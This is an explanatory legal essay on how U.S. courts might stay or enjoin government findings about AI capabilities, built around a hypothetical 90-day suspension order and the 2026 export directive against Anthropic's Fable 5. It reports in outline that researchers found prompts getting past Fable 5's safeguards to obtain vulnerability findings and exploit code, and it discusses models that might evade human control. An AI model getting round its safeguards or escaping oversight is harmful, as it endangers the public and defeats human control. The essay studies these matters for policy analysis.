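# Stays and Preliminary Injunctions Against Government Findings About AI Capabilities

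## What a capability determination does before a court has reviewed it

A company that objects to a U.S. government decision can ask a federal court to strike it down, but the court often needs months to reach a judgment. The decision normally remains in force until then. A judge can suspend it earlier with a stay, which temporarily removes its legal force, or with a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce it. Judges have ruled on such requests for decades, in disputes over matters including pesticides, medicines and deportations.

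Findings about AI now raise the same problem. Governments have begun to test whether the most advanced AI models can do specific dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or carry out AI research without human help. A capability determination is an official finding that a model can do such a thing, with legal duties or restrictions that follow from it. A developer that thinks the finding is wrong will want a court to suspend it at once. The government will answer that a suspension exposes the public to the danger it has just identified.

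### The finding and its consequences

A capability determination combines a claim about a model with an order to its developer. Officials reach the claim by choosing a set of tasks, running the model on them and setting a threshold score, and each of those choices is open to dispute. A test research project may overstate the model's ability if it has cleaner data and a clearer question than real research offers, or understate it if the model lacks tools or time that its developer could easily supply.

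The command can be mild or severe. A reporting duty requires the developer to tell the government about test results or accidents. A deployment ban forbids offering the model to outsiders. A suspension of internal use goes further and stops the developer's own staff from running the model. For a model that can do AI research, this last restriction matters most. A deployment ban alone would not prevent the feared activity, because the model could write the code and run the experiments for its successor without being released.

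The harm from wrongly suspending a determination also depends on what the determination requires or forbids. If a court suspends a reporting duty and later upholds it, the developer files its report late. If a court suspends a deployment ban, the developer may publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody can recall them. If a court suspends a ban on internal use, the company keeps using the model for research, and a later judgment cannot erase what the company has learned.

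The court does not declare the finding false in any of these cases. The written finding remains, and customers, investors and foreign governments can still read and act on it.

### The position in December 2026

By December 2026 the federal government had a procedure for making findings about AI capabilities but had attached almost no legal consequences to it. President Trump established the procedure in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Skill at AI research or biology does not count toward that designation.

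Developers participate voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help select those partners. Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

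A court has little to suspend when a developer disputes its designation. The designation by itself imposes no duty, and the order's closing provisions create no right that a private party could enforce against the government.

Even a voluntary framework may put practical pressure on developers. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked which models it covered and who had access to it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. As his title suggests, the worry is that the framework will work as a licensing system. If officials and customers come to treat the designation as a condition of release, it may harm a developer much as a ban would,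 without giving the developer a binding order to challenge in court.

The disclaimer also covers only what that section of the order authorizes. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and in the same month the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. The accord that the administration signed with leading AI companies in September is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety.

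So far, express binding powers exist only in bills. These would require NSA review before release (MeriTalk, November), let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), and let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

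No ruling on whether to stay a capability determination had come to light by early December 2026, which is unsurprising given how few binding determinations there were to challenge. The nearest decision concerned a different kind of finding, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to national security. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California held that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government. Because that dispute concerned officials' motives, it leaves open how a court would treat a sincere finding about what a model can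 do when the developer's own engineers believe the finding is mistaken.

### A 90-day order

Suppose Congress has given the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue binding orders to AI developers. The Secretary finds that a developer's newest model can carry out AI research without human help, and orders the developer to suspend all internal use of the model for 90 days. The emergency order takes effect before any full hearing because the Secretary believes the danger is imminent. The developer receives the order on March 1 and sues on March 2, arguing that the government's testers misread their results. It says the model does well on set exercises but still needs people to choose the questions and catch the errors.

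These terms are close to those of a real proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part, and the order would bind the developer as soon as it was served. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

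The invented case is simpler than the bill in one respect. The bill requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which it ties to large harms from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The bill does not list ability at AI research among these contributions.

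A Secretary acting under the bill would have to infer the harm from the capability, perhaps by arguing that a model able to improve its own successors would soon escape its developer's control. The developer could then accept the test results and challenge only that inference.

In November, Representative Trahan was reworking the bill to cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI models while people do little of the work. Her changes would require disclosures and audits of this kind of research, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

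### The vocabulary of interim relief

On March 2 the developer will ask for interim relief, a general term for court orders that govern the parties' position until the court decides the case. As the movant (the party asking for the order), the developer bears the burden of justifying it.

A stay would suspend the legal force of the Secretary's order. Lawyers use the same word when a higher court suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal. A preliminary injunction is directed at people instead, and would forbid the Secretary and the department's staff to enforce the order before final judgment. The practical result for the developer may be the same.

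Most challenges to federal agencies are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Section 705 allows a court to postpone the effect of an agency's action while the case continues, which is called a section 705 postponement. A judge who needs a few days to read the papers can issue an administrative stay, a short suspension while the judge considers the request.

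The arguments are then mostly about harm. Irreparable harm is injury that a later judgment or payment cannot remedy. The balance of equities compares the harm that would follow from granting interim relief with the harm that would follow from refusing it.

If the developer wins the whole case, the court may order vacatur, a final judgment that deprives the agency's action of legal effect. Relief is universal when it stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who did not sue. Whether relief is universal hardly matters while the Secretary's order names one developer and one model, but it would matter a great deal if the Secretary restricted every model above a certain test score and only one company sued.

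A recent case against a state law shows how these terms work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked the federal courts for an injunction to halt a Minnesota ban on AI-generated fake nude images while it argued that the ban was unconstitutional. A trial judge refused in September 2026 because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to seek emergency relief. On October 2 a federal appeals court granted the injunction, as reported in The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*.

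### Why the first ruling may be the only one that matters

The Secretary's order expires on May 30. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure the government has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer is not due until about May 1, when the order has 29 days left. The court must still obtain the record on which the Secretary acted, read both sides' arguments and understand a technical dispute about test design. A judge can shorten this timetable, and can even combine the hearing on interim relief with the trial, but three months is still very little time for a case of this kind.

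Even interim relief can take up a large share of the 90 days. xAI won its injunction 62 days after Minnesota's law took effect on August 1. The trial judge blamed the company for part of that delay, which the company disputed, and a developer that sues immediately should get relief sooner. But a developer that loses in the trial court and wins on appeal after 62 days would recover its model with four weeks of the 90 days remaining.

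If no court intervenes before May 30, the developer will have obeyed the order in full. The government may then argue that the case is moot, meaning that there is no live dispute left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for review and are likely to recur, and the developer might qualify because the Secretary can issue a new order on a fresh finding. Winning under that exception would help the developer with the next order, but it would not restore the spring lost to this one.

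Losing 90 days harms an AI developer more than it would harm a company in most other industries. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow by about two-thirds during a 90-day order and eightfold during a year of litigation. Test results don't measure sales, and a developer may have other models that the order does not cover. But a model that leads its field in March may be ordinary by the time a judge decides that its developer should have been allowed to use it.

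The same speed counts against a stay. Suppose the judge suspends the order on March 10. The developer then has 81 days to run the model freely, and if the Secretary was right, the model can do AI research without human direction during that time. It might find better training methods or produce a stronger successor. A judgment for the government in the autumn could forbid further use of the model, but any new methods or successor would already exist.

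The evidence also goes out of date. By the autumn the developer may have retrained the model, so the tests the Secretary relied on in March would cover a version that nobody runs any more. Both sides therefore have good reason to argue their full case when interim relief is requested, and the judge will have to decide the request on whatever evidence they can assemble within days.

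## Which order a developer can ask for, and from which court

On March 2 the developer's lawyers must choose between asking for a stay of the Secretary's order and an injunction against the Secretary. Either would let the company's researchers use the model again. The choice affects what the company must offer in return and how much risk it faces if a higher court later finds the order lawful.

### Stays and injunctions

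The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference between a stay and an injunction in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation case. Congress had forbidden courts to "enjoin" a deportation without clear and convincing evidence that it was unlawful, and the government argued that this limit also covered stays. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, because a stay works by "temporarily suspending the source of authority to act" and does not direct anyone's conduct. Nken could therefore ask for a stay under the ordinary test, which is easier to meet.

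Roberts accepted that stays and injunctions overlap in practice, and Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Nken was really asking the court to restrain officials. But the distinction can decide a case when Congress has limited only one of them. If a future AI statute restricted injunctions against emergency orders but did not mention stays, a developer could rely on *Nken* to argue that courts may still stay those orders.

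A stay may also protect a developer that wins early and loses later better than an injunction would. Suppose a judge issues an injunction, the company runs the model for six weeks, and a higher court then reverses. The Secretary's order existed throughout, and the government might seek penalties for that period. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), a dispute over an Illinois takeover law, Justice John Paul Stevens thought an injunction gives no immunity from such penalties. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought it does, and the Court did not settle the point. With a stay, the company can answer that the order had no legal force while it was running the model.

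### The text of section 705

Courts were staying agency orders before the APA existed. In *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Frankfurter, 1942), the commission had allowed a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, to move to the frequency of a Cincinnati station and more than double its power without a hearing. The Cincinnati station's owner appealed and asked for a stay. The statute allowed the appeal but did not mention stays, and the appeals court's six judges split evenly on whether they could grant one. Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, held that they could, because an appeal would be an "idle ceremony" if the situation had changed beyond repair before the judges could correct the agency's mistake.

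Congress wrote the power into the APA four years later. The Supreme Court said in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974) that section 705 was mainly meant to reflect the law of *Scripps-Howard*, according to Just Security's *The APA Authorizes “Universal” Stays of Agency Action*.

The section, titled *Relief pending review* in the U.S. Code, has two sentences. The first lets an agency postpone the effective date of its own action during judicial review if it "finds that justice so requires". The Secretary could use this power to delay a finding's effective date for two weeks while a judge reads the papers. Even after finding imminent danger, the Secretary might prefer a short pause on agreed terms, such as a log of every experiment the model runs, to an emergency hearing that the government could lose.

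The other sentence gives a similar power to every court that might review the case, including the Supreme Court. A court may act "on such conditions as may be required" and only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". A judge could therefore suspend only part of a ban, for example by letting the developer use the model to fix faults in its existing products but not to train a successor.

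Within those limits, the court may act to "postpone the effective date of an agency action or to preserve status or rights". The Harvard Law Review note *Halting Administrative Action in the Supreme Court* (2024) treats this as a choice between a stay, which postpones the action, and an injunction, which preserves status or rights. The note relies partly on Louis Jaffe's 1965 treatise on administrative law, which compared the power to preserve rights with courts' general power to issue any orders they need to protect their jurisdiction. Courts can use that general power to require action as well as to forbid it.

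A developer would need that second option if Congress required a licence to run an advanced model and the Secretary refused to grant one, because suspending the refusal would not produce a licence. Frankfurter made the same point about broadcasters, writing that a stay of such a refusal would "stay nothing". A company whose licence was about to expire could ask the court to preserve its status, but a new applicant would have no status to preserve. The developer in the invented case is better placed than either of them because it was free to use the model until March 1, and suspending the Secretary's order restores that freedom.

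Section 705 applies only to agencies, and the President is not an agency (Reiter 2025, *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA*). If the President imposed the 90-day suspension himself, the developer would have to ask for an ordinary injunction. If the President told the Secretary to act and the Secretary exercised some judgment in doing so, the APA would normally apply.

### Orders that have already taken effect

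To postpone something usually means to put it off before it happens, so the government can argue that a court cannot postpone an order that is already in force. In *Becerra v. Department of the Interior* (2017), a federal court in California accepted a version of this argument against the government, holding that the department could not use section 705 to postpone a royalty rule that had already taken effect.

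That case concerned an agency's power over its own rule. If the same limit applied to courts, it would hurt AI developers badly. An emergency order like the Secretary's binds the company as soon as officials serve it, so the company could never get to court before the order took effect. It would have to rely instead on the court's power to preserve status or rights, and ask for an injunction.

Judges have often gone ahead despite the objection. In August 2025, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. stayed a Homeland Security designation that had expanded fast-track deportation seven months earlier. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the stay in *Make the Road New York v. Mullin* (2026). Two of the three judges found no obstacle to the trial court's power to issue it, although Judge Neomi Rao had earlier written that the court had no such power. The panel still vacated the stay because Rao and one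 other judge thought the designation was probably constitutional. The ruling on the trial court's power helps a developer, but another court could distinguish it because the case arose under an immigration statute with its own rules on judicial review.

A challenger with advance warning can avoid the question by getting a ruling before the government's decision takes effect. In *Doe v. Noem* (2026), six people from Myanmar went to a U.S. District Court to challenge the end of their temporary protection from deportation. The judge ruled in their favour on January 23, three days before the protection was due to end.

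### Restraining orders, injunctions and security

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers preliminary injunctions and temporary restraining orders. A temporary restraining order is an emergency injunction that lasts until the judge can hold a proper hearing. If a statute sends the case straight to an appeals court, Rule 18 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure applies instead.

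| Order | How long it lasts | Security | Immediate appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | 14 days if the judge has not heard the other side, with one extension of the same length | Rule 65(c) | Usually none |
| Preliminary injunction | Until final judgment | Rule 65(c) | Yes |
| Section 705 postponement | Until review ends | Conditions set by the court | Appeals courts have heard them |
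| Stay under Appellate Rule 18 | Until the appeals court decides the case | The court may ask for a bond | Application to the Supreme Court |

A judge cannot avoid an appeal by renewing a restraining order indefinitely. In *Sampson* the Supreme Court treated a restraining order that had run past the permitted time as a preliminary injunction, which the government could appeal.

Security is money that the party who wins an injunction puts up to cover the restrained party's costs and damages if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Judges have often set a token amount in suits against the government, but in March 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum telling agencies to ask for enough security to cover the government's potential losses.

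A security bond works poorly in a dispute about a dangerous capability. If a judge wrongly restrains the Secretary, the department's costs may be little more than staff time. The people the Secretary's order was meant to protect are not parties, and the bond would not compensate them. A condition keeping the model on isolated computers would do more for them than even a very large bond.

It is unclear whether Rule 65(c) applies when a court uses section 705. According to *Halting Administrative Action in the Supreme Court*, the Attorney General's Manual on the APA, an early Justice Department guide, took the view that the ordinary procedures for preliminary injunctions would apply. A developer could reply that in section 705 Congress gave courts a separate power to set conditions and did not require money.

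The two orders also differ in how a court enforces them. Officials who disobey an injunction risk contempt, which can mean fines or jail. A stay doesn't command officials to do or refrain from anything, so they can't disobey it. If the Secretary tried to enforce a stayed order, the company could argue that the order had no force and then ask for an injunction as well.

### Cases that begin in an appeals court

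Most APA suits begin in a district court, the federal trial court. But as Reiter points out, some statutes, including the Federal Power Act and the Securities Exchange Act, send challenges directly to a court of appeals. Congress could do the same for AI orders.

Under Appellate Rule 18, the developer would ordinarily have to ask the Secretary for a stay before asking the court, unless it could show that doing so would be impracticable. With 90 days at stake, its lawyers would probably send the request on the day the order arrived, demand an answer within a day and prepare the court papers in the meantime. Its motion to the court must include the relevant parts of the agency's record and sworn statements on any disputed facts.

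This route removes one layer of review and puts the case before three judges at once, but the developer would lose the chance to call witnesses. A district judge can ask the government's testers why they chose a particular set of research tasks and the company's engineers where the model fails. Appeals judges would normally have to rely on written statements.

The route also affects where the case is heard. A developer based in San Francisco could bring a district court suit there or in Washington, and would choose the court with the more favourable precedents. If several companies ask different appeals courts within ten days to review the same order, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random. Reiter notes that district court suits are not assigned this way, and he would extend the random selection to them.

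### From the first ruling to the Supreme Court

If Congress has left the case to the district courts, a developer could file on March 2 and ask for both a restraining order and a section 705 postponement. The judge might grant the restraining order on March 4 and replace it with a postponement on March 10. Replacing it in six days would be fast. Cobb (2026), a district judge in Washington, took a month to make the same change in a dispute over a Homeland Security notice policy, issuing a restraining order on February 2 and a section 705 stay on March 2.

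A judge who must rule quickly has to trust what the lawyers say about the facts. In an immigration case in the Southern District of New York, government lawyers wrote in March 2026 to withdraw a factual statement that had been central to a section 705 ruling six months earlier. If a correction took that long in the AI case, the Secretary's order would expire before it arrived.

The government lost on March 10, so it becomes the movant and must justify suspending the judge's ruling, much as the developer had to justify suspending the Secretary's order. It would ordinarily ask the same judge first. In the Myanmar case, the government asked Judge Kennelly to stay his own order postponing the end of the protections. If the judge refuses, the government goes to the court of appeals and then to the Supreme Court.

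A developer can win repeatedly in the lower courts and still lose the benefit of winning. The U.S. government's application to the Supreme Court in *Noem v. National TPS Alliance* (2025) lists the rulings in a case about Venezuelans with temporary protected status. A district judge postponed the Secretary's decision to end their protection on March 31, 2025, and refused to stay that postponement on April 4. The Supreme Court stayed it on May 19, after it had been in force for seven weeks. The appeals court for the western states did not uphold the postponement on its merits until August 29, in an opinion by Wardlaw (2025) in *National TPS Alliance v. Noem*.

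On the same timetable, the AI developer could use its model from March 10 until late April, but would then be barred from using it for the order's last month. It could use the model again on May 30 unless Congress had provided that a stay pauses the 90-day period.

The government's request for a stay can also take months to resolve, which helps whichever side won in the lower court. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, and a district judge blocked the dismissal. The appeals court refused to stay that ruling on September 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*. The government's request was then pending at the Supreme Court until June 29, 2026, when the Court denied it in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). By then the district judge's order had kept Cook in office for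 more than nine months. A similar delay would be enough for a developer that had won in the lower court and whose problem would last only 90 days.

If the U.S. Supreme Court grants a stay, it normally lasts for the rest of the case. In *Trump v. California* (2026), the Court suspended an injunction against an executive order on elections until the appeal and any Supreme Court review were over. The Secretary's order would have expired long before then.

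The Court can also take up the whole dispute early. The government asked it to do so on March 11, 2026, in a case about protections for Haitians. The justices heard argument on April 29, but Executive Functions reported that the case was still pending in mid-June, more than 90 days after the request.

Even a win on the merits in an appeals court can take effect too late to help the government. The ruling usually takes effect only when the court issues a formal mandate, normally 52 days later in a civil case involving the federal government. After winning the deportation case, *Make the Road New York v. Huffman*, in June 2026, the government had to ask the D.C. Circuit for a full stay or a faster mandate (Wilczynski, Wick and colleagues, 2026). If the government won the AI appeal on April 15, the mandate would not normally issue until June 6, a week after the Secretary's order had expired.

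If the developer instead loses in both lower courts, it may ask the Supreme Court to suspend the order, but its chances would be worse than the government's. *Halting Administrative Action in the Supreme Court* describes a line of opinions in which justices required an applicant's rights to be "indisputably clear" before they would grant an injunction that lower courts had denied. The Court did not apply that standard in 2021 when it blocked California's limits on gatherings at home during the pandemic. Government lawyers argue for the higher standard whenever someone asks the justices to halt an agency's action, and challengers usually answer that section 705 allows a stay on the ordinary showing. The note supports the government's position on the ground that justices with little time and no full argument should hesitate to overrule judges who have studied the case.

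### Administrative stays

An appeals court may need days to decide whether to suspend the March 10 ruling. It can issue an administrative stay, which would put the Secretary's order back into force until it decides.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed administrative stays in *United States v. Texas* (2024), drawing on Rachel Bayefsky's article *Administrative Stays: Power and Procedure* (2022). An appeals court had used one to let a Texas immigration law take effect, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Barrett wrote that no single test governs these stays, and that they reflect a "first-blush judgment about the relative consequences" of letting a ruling take effect. She also warned that a court should not leave one in place to avoid deciding the underlying request.

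Judges often say that an administrative stay preserves the status quo, but in the AI case the two sides would disagree about what that is. The developer would point to the period before March 1, when its researchers were using the model. The government would point to the moment just before the judge intervened, when the order was in force. A judge who thinks only about the consequences will probably ask which mistake would be harder to undo over the next week, and might answer before reading any of the test results.

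District judges have less room to block the government temporarily while they consider a request. In January 2025 a judge in Washington briefly blocked a government-wide pause on grants and loans with what she called an administrative stay. The D.C. Circuit's *Kingdom v. Trump* (2026) casts doubt on that approach. A trial judge had renewed an injunction about prisoners' medical care to give himself time to consider a new prison policy. Two appeals judges saw no clear legal basis for such an "administrative injunction" and stayed it. They also noted that a restraining order requires the same showing as a preliminary injunction. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, arguing that the injunction only continued the care the prisoners were already receiving and that the government had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm.

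*Kingdom* involved a special statute on prison litigation, so it does not rule out a short freeze under section 705. Still, a careful developer would include enough evidence about the tests in its first papers to support a finding that the Secretary is probably wrong, rather than ask the judge only for time.

### What a Supreme Court stay means for the next developer

If the Supreme Court stays a ruling that favoured one developer, and a second developer then sues over an order against a different model, the district judge in the second case has to decide how much weight to give the earlier stay.

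In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Supreme Court stayed a lower court's order reinstating members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission whom President Trump had dismissed. The Court relied on its earlier interim order in *Trump v. Wilcox*, which concerned officials at other agencies. It said that interim orders do not settle the merits but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases", in a passage Reiter quotes.

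A month later, the Court partly sided with the government in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a dispute over cancelled research grants. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh rebuked lower-court judges for disregarding the Court's interim orders. The trial judge, William Young, apologized and said he had not understood such orders to be precedent.

Critics object that judges cannot follow reasoning they have not seen. The dissent in *Wilcox*, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, complained that the Court normally grants a stay only when it thinks the applicant will probably win, but the majority claimed it had not reached that conclusion. A later post on the blog complained more broadly that the Court rarely gives its reasons in emergency cases. Reiter also cites a federal appeals court's warning that a full hearing would be pointless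 if an earlier stay had implicitly decided the dispute.

The main defence of requiring district judges to follow the Supreme Court's interim rulings is consistency. Justice Kavanaugh argued in *Trump v. CASA* that whether a major new federal policy can be enforced in the years before a final judgment should often have the same answer nationwide, and that the Court's interim rulings can provide it. If district judges could ignore those rulings, the government would have to bring near-identical disputes back to the justices one at a time.

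In the case about Venezuelan migrants, the Court applied this reasoning even after a final judgment. After the first stay, the district judge gave final judgment for the migrants, and the government asked for another stay. National TPS Alliance (2025) argued that the earlier stay did not justify a second one. The Court granted it anyway in October 2025, explaining in a short order that the legal arguments and the harms on each side had generally not changed.

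The Court has explained some of its later interim rulings more fully. In *Cook* it published a long opinion resting on a narrow ground, the President's failure to give Cook notice and a chance to respond. Justice Alito thought the Court should have resolved the request "in a brief order last fall", according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*. In November 2026 the Court stayed an injunction about a waiver of environmental laws, explaining that the trial judge probably lacked jurisdiction over the claim (Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues, 2026).

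Reasons of that kind would help the second developer's judge. If the justices had stayed the first ruling because the developer sued in the wrong court, their order would have no bearing on whether the government's tests were sound. If they had held that the Secretary probably had the legal power to suspend internal use, the second judge should generally follow them on that question, since it does not depend on the model. The second developer could still argue that its own model had failed the research tasks, or that the testers had misread its results. If the justices gave no reasons for the stay, the judge would have to guess which of these questions they had considered.

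## The 2026 export-control directive and the limits of APA relief

A developer can use section 705 only if the APA governs the order it is challenging. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under an export-control statute that largely excludes the APA. This was the first federal order to take a commercial AI model off the market, and the department withdrew it after 18 days.

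### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away,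 so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, reported losing access at 9:59 that evening.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter contained no technical details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein's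 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

Anthropic replied on the night of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

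The company ran these tests itself, and they address only part of the government's case. If other public models can do the same work, restricting Fable 5 alone achieves little. But a foreign intelligence service might still find Fable 5 useful. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

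Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government broader early access to new models, quicker warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for testing. It reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

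On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

Anthropic could satisfy the government by changing a filter because the dispute was about what outsiders could get the model to do. A filter would help the developer in the hypothetical case less, because the Secretary there objects to the developer's own staff using the model for research, which is a use the company intended.

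### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic appears never to have challenged the directive in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, so the directive applied to them. Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that it could never recover the ground it was losing to competitors.

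The government withdrew the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. There is no known ruling on interim relief.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to control sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a department regulation allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

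Some export lawyers think this was enough. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered software and intangible technology as well as goods. On this view, a cautious agency stops the transfer first and argues about the technical merits later. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and he thinks some of a model's answers could arguably qualify.

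The opposing view rests on the fact that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

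The order was also much broader than the stated danger. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered nearly every foreign national. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

The government could answer that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. The department's rules do not treat giving a foreign national a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

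The critics have the better argument about ordinary users, but their argument is much weaker for foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. A court could therefore suspend the order for customers and leave it in force for those employees. Rozenshtein notes, though, that some of those employees may be the people best able to fix the weakness.

### The exemption from the APA

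A court could not use section 705 of the APA to postpone an export directive, even if the developer challenging it had the better reading of export law. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from sections 701 to 706 of the APA.

The developer also loses review under section 706, which lets a court set aside an agency decision as arbitrary or capricious. That is the usual way to argue that officials ignored evidence or drew a conclusion their data did not support, as a developer normally would when disputing how the government tested a model.

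Section 706 matters for questions of law too. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on section 706 to hold that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency. A developer challenging an export directive may therefore be unable to win just by showing that its reading of the Act is the better one.

A challenger could argue that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" the Act. The challenger would say that using a model isn't an export, so Lutnick was acting outside the Act and the APA applies. A judge may be reluctant to accept this, because any claim that the department had misread the Act would then escape the exemption.

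The Secretary's choice of statute could therefore determine whether the developer can seek relief under section 705. If he issued the hypothetical 90-day order under a new AI law, section 705 would be available unless Congress excluded it. If he used his export powers, it would not be available. However, an export directive can keep foreign nationals away from a model but gives him no obvious way to stop American employees from using it for research inside the company.

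### Claims that do not need the APA

Without the APA, the developer can still argue that the Secretary exceeded his statutory authority (an ultra vires claim). The standard is very demanding. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. The Court allowed one in *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), where a labour board had put professional and other employees in one bargaining unit without a vote that the statute expressly required. The developer would need to show a violation about as clear as that one.

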